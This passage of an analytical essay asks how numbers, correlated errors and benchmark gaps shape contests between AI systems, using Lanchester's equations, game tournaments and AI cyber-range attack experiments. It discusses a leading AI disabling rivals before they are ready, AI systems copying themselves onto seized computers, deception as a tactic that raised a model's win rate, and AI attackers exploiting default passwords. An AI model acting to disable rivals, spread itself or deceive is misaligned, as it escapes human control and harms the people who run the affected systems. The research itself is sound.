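| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

As both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first, because two small random searches rarely find the same flaw. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws remain for the attacker to find alone. The attacker's lead also becomes less useful. With twice the defender's effort, the attacker gains 25 extra flaws when the defender has found half of them, but only one when the defender has found 90.

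Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for an invasion. Their example has a front with ten points, and an attacker needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through there. The largest force that fits at one point counts as 1. If each army has a total strength of 1, the attacker masses at one point and gets 0.8 through. If each has 2, the attacker gets 1.2 through. If each has 5, nothing gets through, because the defender can hold every point.

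Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, though it could also arise without them. The conditions are that a fully defended point is safe, a rich enough defender can cover every point, the attacker can exploit any gaps until then, and a success at one point counts as a success overall. Missile defence is probably an exception, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they could cover every path. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor hits half the time, a quarter of the missiles get through. That is an average of 2.5 out of 10 or 250 out of 1,000, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

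To cover every software flaw, people have to repair flaws as well as find them, and repairs are far behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 AI-found flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. At that rate, about 4%, a defender that found 90 of 100 flaws would repair fewer than four of them. An attacker equally good at finding flaws would then have more than 80 it could use, instead of the 9 it would have if the defender had repaired all 90.

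The true position may be better than this, because maintainers may still be working through recent reports. Attackers also exploit only about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). But if the defender had ten more AI systems looking for flaws, they would mostly lengthen the queue of flaws awaiting repair, unless they also wrote and tested the repairs.

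### Do the rivals' strengths add up?

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same software flaws, since fewer flaws are then known only to the attacker. Similarity between AI systems could therefore make software safer, but it is a handicap for rivals who want to pool their judgement.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by 1.7%. If the errors had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been 74–79%. A model tended to make much the same mistake each time it answered a question. When copies of a model discussed their answers, they agreed much more closely, but their shared error hardly changed. Mixing different models helped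 a little, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly more accurate than a team of copies of the best model.

The statistics behind this are simple. If the errors of N systems have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. For copies of one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91, so no number of copies is worth more than 1.1 independent systems.

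Larger models share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three leading model families on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on 500 calculation problems. The table uses the formula to show what ten systems would be worth in each case.

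| Whose errors | Correlation | Independent systems that ten are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 2.7–5.3 |
| Five models, calculation problems | 0.38–0.65 | 1.5–2.3 |
| Different small models, estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Three leading model families, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Copies of one small model, estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |

(The figures for calculation problems are rougher, because they compare right and wrong answers, not the size of errors.)

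Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more of their errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent.

Voting can even make a group less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper interprets as knowledge that the group has but cannot extract by voting. That interpretation is too generous, because each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would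 include the right answer 98.7% of the time. A group benefits from having one member with the right answer only if it can identify that member.

### Copies blur quality and quantity

Adding copies can help much more when a computer can check the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of non-stop work for one agent. Thousands of wrong attempts do little harm if one attempt is right and a computer can confirm it. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. The agents could also divide up the work, which doesn't help when they are all guessing the same number.

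An observer could call the Navier–Stokes result the work of one extraordinary system or of 10,000 lesser ones. This choice affects how much of a side's strength Lanchester's equations attribute to numbers and how much to quality. Suppose that a leading company runs three times as many copies as a rival, and each copy has a 20% attrition-rate advantage. The leader is 3.6 times as strong under the linear law and 10.8 times as strong under the square law. Someone who counts each company's AI as one unit would treat the sides as equal in number and attribute the whole difference to quality.

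Numbers can also grow during the contest. In Lanchester's equations, a soldier put out of action never returns, but an AI system can start new copies or restore damaged ones from backups. It might also take over a rival's computers and run itself on them.

Price complicates the count further. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers, gives Meta's Muse Ember a score of 36 on its Intelligence Index and the larger Muse Wonder 44. According to its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026), Muse Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder, so the price of one attempt by Muse Wonder buys about 50 by Muse Ember. The 50 attempts may be the better purchase if a computer can check the answers, but if the task is a forecast that nobody can check in advance, many of them would probably repeat the same error.

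### Why a benchmark gap is not a multiplier

Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the same index in November 2026, at 65. That is about 1.5 times Muse Wonder's 44, but it does not mean that one Fable offsets one and a half Muse Wonders.

Suppose for simplicity that each score is the percentage of equally hard tasks that a model completes. Fable would then succeed 1.5 times as often as Muse Wonder on a single task. On a job that requires completing ten such tasks, it would succeed about 50 times as often. If the tasks were much easier, both models would score close to 100 and the gap would almost disappear. The index does not measure how well a model performs while another model is trying to stop it.

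Direct contests measure how much stronger one AI system is than another, but the results depend heavily on the contest. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the liars among them. In chess, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 392 points above GPT-5.2, a gap that normally means winning about 90% of the points between them. In poker, GPT-5.2 beat every opponent, while Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall. In Werewolf, Gemini 3 Pro again ranked near the top.

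Even within one game, a low-ranked system can beat a higher-ranked one more often than not. GPT-5 mini finished last in poker by a wide margin, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. A leading AI system might therefore be better than its rivals on average and still lose to one of them in the contest that matters. This becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows, whether or not they cooperate.

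### One stronger model against several others

Few experiments come close to the case of one strong system facing several weaker ones. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player game of conquest in which players negotiate in private and can break their promises. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of its games against three opponents from a pool of six models, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equal.

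If a player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 2.4 times as strong as its average opponent. This is the nearest thing to a measured strength multiplier for an AI system facing several others, but Gemini's opponents were also fighting each other. If they had allied against it and their strengths had added up, it would have needed to be 3 times as strong as the average opponent to have an even chance of winning. Some of the models in the pool were small and cheap, so Gemini was probably less than 2.4 times as strong as its closest competitors.

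Alliances made a large difference. When O'Neill and colleagues barred one player from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%, a loss of half its strength by the same conversion. When they told a player to deceive others where necessary, its win rate rose to 32.7%, a gain in strength of about 70% with the same underlying model. So part of what looks like an AI system's quality comes from how people instruct it to play, much as part of what looks like an army's quality comes from force employment.

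Weaker systems may struggle to work together even when they share an aim. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested teams of AI players in simple games against a baseline, the result when no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) scored below this baseline in several kinds of game, including the "best shot" game, where one player's effort is enough for everybody. Defenders face a similar problem if each leaves it to the others to deal with an intruder. The leading commercial models may coordinate better, but they were left out of the team games because of the cost.

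Rivals do not need an alliance if each can protect itself in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI system that tries to disable a rival before the rival is ready. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far behind the leader the rival is. In one of their examples, reading the numbers as days, the lag is 60, the attack takes 6 and the defence takes 3. The leader has 63 days and needs only 6.

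More rivals make this harder, because the leader must divide its resources among them and defeat every one. If the time it needs grows in proportion to their number, it can disable ten rivals in 60 days, but an eleventh would bring the total to 66 days, which is too late. Each added rival also gives the leader another chance to fail. If each attack independently has a 90% chance of success, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. But if the rivals all run the same software, one weakness may be enough to defeat all of them, and the chance of complete success rises towards 90%.

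### Does an edge still pay through the opponent's mistakes?

In Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting, the Americans' better technology saved far more of their vehicles when the Iraqis made mistakes than when they made none. Something similar happened in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Opus 4.6 attacked practice networks. Some of the defenders also used Opus 4.6, while others used alias2-mini, a smaller model from the researchers' own company. The smaller model captured nothing when it attacked the first set of networks itself.

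With no defenders, the attacker captured all six targets on a network of six machines and 20 on a network of 30. With a separate alias2-mini defender on every machine, it captured none on either network in an hour. A single alias2-mini agent with control of all 30 machines did just as well, so the defence did not need 30 weaker agents to stop the stronger attacker. A defender on only one of the 30 machines hardly helped, because the attacker went round it.

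Access to every machine therefore mattered more than the number of agents. On the larger network, the successful defenders also blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers, which would stop a real company from doing business.

The attacker did much better against a more realistic company network. With no defender, it took over 11 of the 13 machines it found in just over four hours. It used only default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, without exploiting any software flaws. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, it changed many of the passwords but left the default one on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords. The attacker read them and won after 12 hours, with six machines under its control.

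The alias2-mini defender used 66 agents in parallel. They noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but never changed the important passwords. After four hours they locked themselves out of their own machine. The attacker again took over 11 machines, in about the same time as with no defence.

On another network, which already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, the attacker took over nothing against either defender, even though Alias2-mini had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. But these runs lasted less than seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over the whole network, so it might have succeeded with more time.

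The same attacker therefore took over nearly everything or nothing, depending mostly on passwords and access. Biddle's point about mistakes describes that fairly well, and no single multiplier could. The evidence is thin, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each combination of attacker and defender only once on the more realistic networks. They also gave the defenders a map of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start, and used instructions they had developed for Opus 4.6.

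Biddle's finding also has limits that matter more for AI. An AI attacker may find flaws that nobody knew about, and even a careful defender may have no protection against them. A mistake that many machines share, such as a default password, can expose them all at once, whereas American crews had to find and hit each Iraqi tank separately. We also can't work out from the finding how large an edge an attacker needs. But an inspector can check a network for default passwords and unpatched flaws before anyone attacks it, which is much easier than judging an army's tactics in peacetime.
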